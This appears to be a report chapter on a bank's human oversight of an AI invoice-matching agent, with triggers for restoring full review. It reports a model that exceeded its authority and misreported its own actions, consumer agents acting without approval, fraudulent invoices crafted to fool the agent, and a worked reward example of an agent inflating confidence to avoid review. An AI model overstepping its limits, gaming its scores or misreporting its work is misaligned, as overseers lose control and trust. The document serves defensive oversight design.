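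A supplier's update can change the agent's answers, its scores or both. Members of a UK industry group noted in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that updates often come at short notice. One sign that an update has changed the agent is a sudden shift in the share of matches above the threshold. If the share rises from 88% to 96% overnight, the agent may have improved, or it may only be giving higher scores. The accounts department can run the old and new versions on the same set of past invoices with known answers, which takes little time and shows whether any answers have got worse. It then needs a fresh random sample, as it did before launch, to estimate the error rate among released items.

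Where the contract allows, the bank should keep the old version until the new one passes. Otherwise, the clerk should review everything until then. The FSB describes banks that require vendors to notify them of changes and also check the vendors' release notes for unapproved features. An update may leave the invoice agent's matching accuracy unchanged but let it email suppliers.

### Many errors from one cause

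Suppose a large supplier changes its invoice layout, and the agent starts reading the amount before tax as the total. As a result, 100 of the 4,400 matches released that week are wrong. The random sample of 50 has about a 32% chance of containing none of them, and if it contains one, the tally rises by only one point.

A simpler check, comparing the weekly totals paid to each supplier, would catch this sooner. With tax at 20%, the total paid to that supplier falls by a sixth, and a program can flag the drop. Once the department knows the cause, it can stop releasing that supplier's invoices while it continues to pay others, then find past matches with the same layout and correct them.

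The problem is larger for audit firms. In Raconteur's *Automated auditors*, Datoo warns that errors can spread across several audits before anyone notices.

Correcting only the errors someone has pointed out is not enough. The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which opposing lawyers found invented quotations in an AI-assisted brief. The lawyer who signed it filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the false quotes but still described the cases wrongly. The court later sanctioned him personally. An accounts department would make a similar mistake if it repaid one supplier without looking for others affected by the same fault.

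### Documents written to mislead the agent

A fraudster can send small invoices to learn which ones the bank pays quickly, then copy their features in a larger one so that it also gets a high score. A weekly random sample of 50 invoices from 4,400 has only about a 1% chance of including any particular one, so it offers little protection against a rare attack.

The department should look for traces that the fraudster can't easily avoid, such as several suppliers suddenly sharing an account number or a run of invoices just below the approval limit. The agent may also open records it doesn't need for the match, which the FSB treats as a possible sign of misuse. If any of these signs appear, the clerk should hold the payment and call the supplier on a number from the bank's own records, since the number on the invoice may be the fraudster's. Staff can then try similar documents on a test copy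 of the agent and share what they learn with other banks.

### Reviewers' skills and incentives

Lighter review could add to the gradual loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues expect among reviewers. A clerk who sees only the 120 doubtful matches each day may forget what a supplier's normal invoice looks like, and her replacement may never learn. If she becomes slower at matching without the agent, or misses more planted errors, she needs practice. She could match some of the weekly sample herself, which would help keep her familiar with normal invoices.

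Incentives can change faster than skills. Suppose the head of accounts has a target to cut escalations by a third. He lowers the threshold for release, and the agent releases 40 more matches a day, four of which are wrong. In the example where six of 880 released matches were wrong, ten of 920 are now wrong, which raises the error rate from 0.7% to 1.1%. The monthly report shows that the clerk has less to read but doesn't show the rise in errors.

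A fall in escalations is a warning sign if the agent's accuracy on a fixed test set has not improved. Someone outside the department should control the escalation threshold, and managers' targets should include the cost of errors as well as the cost of review, because managers judged only on review costs have an incentive to reduce escalations. A software supplier that charges for each match completed without a person would have the same incentive.

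Developers can also create this incentive in a model by rewarding it for finishing tasks without help. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA listed poorly designed reward structures among the risks of agents.

### Confidence in an answer and authority to act

Suppose a supplier offers a 2% discount on a £12,000 invoice if the bank pays today. The agent is 99.9% sure that paying early would save £240, and it is right. But the treasurer may want to keep the cash until the end of the month. The agent may pay only if she has allowed it, and the invoice doesn't show whether she has. If the agent also scored how likely the payment was to be permitted, that score would only be its estimate of her rules.

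FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A clerk without instructions would probably guess that she should ask the treasurer before making a payment, but an agent with access to the payment system may treat that access as permission.

In finance, the documented cases from 2026 involve customers' own agents, not the banks'. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that some American customers had given agents their passwords. The agents were mostly following the customers' instructions, but the banks had not agreed to give them access. A few also appeared to do things their users had not approved, such as calling a bank with a complaint. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

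A more capable model may also be worse at staying within its authority. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it had regressed on what the company calls scope authorisation (Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). It would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist when a task becomes difficult.

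An accounts department that tested only accuracy after an upgrade could miss such a change. The department should also give the agent tasks that it can complete only by exceeding its authority, and count how often the agent stops to ask. Even if the agent stops in all 100 tests, the true rate of violations could still be about 3%, so the payment system must keep enforcing the agent's limits.

In daily use, the sign of failure to watch for is an agent's blocked attempts. According to Gulf News, the chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab receives a daily report of outside agents that tried to log in. A bank could produce a similar report for its own agent. If the invoice agent repeatedly tries to change suppliers' bank details, a manager should suspend its access and find out why. Raising the escalation threshold would not help, because the agent may be very confident about each change.

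### Whether a model could learn to misreport its confidence

In principle, a model could learn to overstate its confidence if its training rewarded it for avoiding review. Suppose a developer gives an agent one point for each match it releases, and deducts 100 points if anyone discovers that the match was wrong. Escalating earns nothing. If p is the chance that the match is right and d is the share of errors that people discover, releasing it earns on average

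1 − 100 × d × (1 − p).

If people discover every error, the agent gains by releasing a match only when p is above 99%. If they discover only one error in ten, it gains whenever p is above 90%. With an escalation threshold of 95%, the agent would then earn more by reporting 95% for a match with a 92% chance of being right than by reporting 92%. Training reinforces whatever earns points, so the agent could learn to do this without intending to deceive.

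Rewarding accurate confidence, as Damani and colleagues did with the Brier score, removes the incentive to overstate confidence only if the developer knows which answers were right. Suppose the developer counts every match the clerk approves as right, and she misses 40% of errors. A match with a 95% chance of being right then has a 97% chance of being counted as right, so the model learns to report 97%.

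No published study appears to show a working agent learning to inflate its confidence scores to avoid review. Good evidence shows that models are often overconfident, but that can happen without any reward for avoiding review. Jain says GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. That concerns its reports of its actions rather than its confidence, but it weakens the case for relying on an agent's account of its own work.

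The bank can respond to a score that is too high before finding out why, since a wrong match scored at 99% does the same harm whether the model was mistaken or had learned to exaggerate. But the bank needs evidence from outside the agent. The payment system's log records what the agent did, and the accountant's weekly sample shows whether it was right. The developer should not train the agent on all the sample results, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of error that the accountant notices.

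Published court cases show that an AI check may add little without a human one, though these cases involve drafting tools and chatbots, not agents. In a New York trademark case described in The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. After he had filed false citations in two more documents, the court entered judgment against his client. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot that had written the draft to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

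### Restoring full review

Before the bank releases the first match, it should write down the conditions for restoring review. Otherwise, a manager who has already moved the clerk to other work will find reasons to wait for another week's results. The FSB prefers firms to set performance thresholds before seeing the outputs, where possible, and suggests defining triggers for changing the form of oversight.

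| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The tally of sampled errors reaches three | The clerk reviews every match |
| Several errors involve one supplier or layout | The clerk reviews that group and checks its past payments |
| The agent releases a payment to a fraudster's account | The duty manager stops all releases until someone explains it |
| The supplier changes the model, or the bank changes its prompt or tools | The clerk reviews every match until the agent passes the tests again |
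| The agent tries to exceed its authority | The duty manager suspends its access |

A named person must receive each alarm and have the power to act on it without permission from the manager whose budget benefits from lighter review. The firm should also test that this person sees the alarms, because staff at Knight Capital left 97 emails unread.

Stopping new releases doesn't correct payments already sent. If the tally reaches three after six weeks, the bank may have 26,400 released matches to reconsider. FINRA's oversight report mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The bank should also record each match's score and the threshold at the time. With these records, it can find the matches made by a faulty version and recheck the largest payments first.

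The bank also needs people to do the returned work. Reading 880 more matches a day at half a minute each takes over seven hours, or about one extra clerk. A bank with ten times the volume would need about ten. If 1,000 matches arrive each day and the staff can read only 500, the backlog reaches 2,500 by the end of the week, and the clerks will be tempted to rush. The bank needs to keep enough people trained, perhaps in other teams, and occasionally practise a day of full review. If it can't find those people at short notice, it should release less work in the first place.

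Stopping an agent suddenly can also do harm. Members of the Bank of England consortium gave the example of a kill switch that impedes payments across the financial system. On a smaller scale, the bank's suppliers may need its payments to cover wages on Friday. The FSB draft allows for a gradual change from autonomous to human operation. The duty manager might first stop releases for the affected suppliers, then have the agent propose matches for the clerk to approve, and turn the agent off only if its proposals are too unreliable to help. If the agent may be compromised, she should turn it off at once and have staff make urgent payments by hand.

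Law firms and auditors need a similar plan for their deadlines. If a law firm suspends its agent the day before a claim expires, a lawyer has to be ready to prepare the documents without it. An audit team may have to delay its report if it can't repeat the agent's work in time.

The duty manager should be able to restore full review on suspicion alone, since a false alarm only creates some extra work. Reducing review again should require the same approval and a new sample, even if the supplier says it has fixed the fault.
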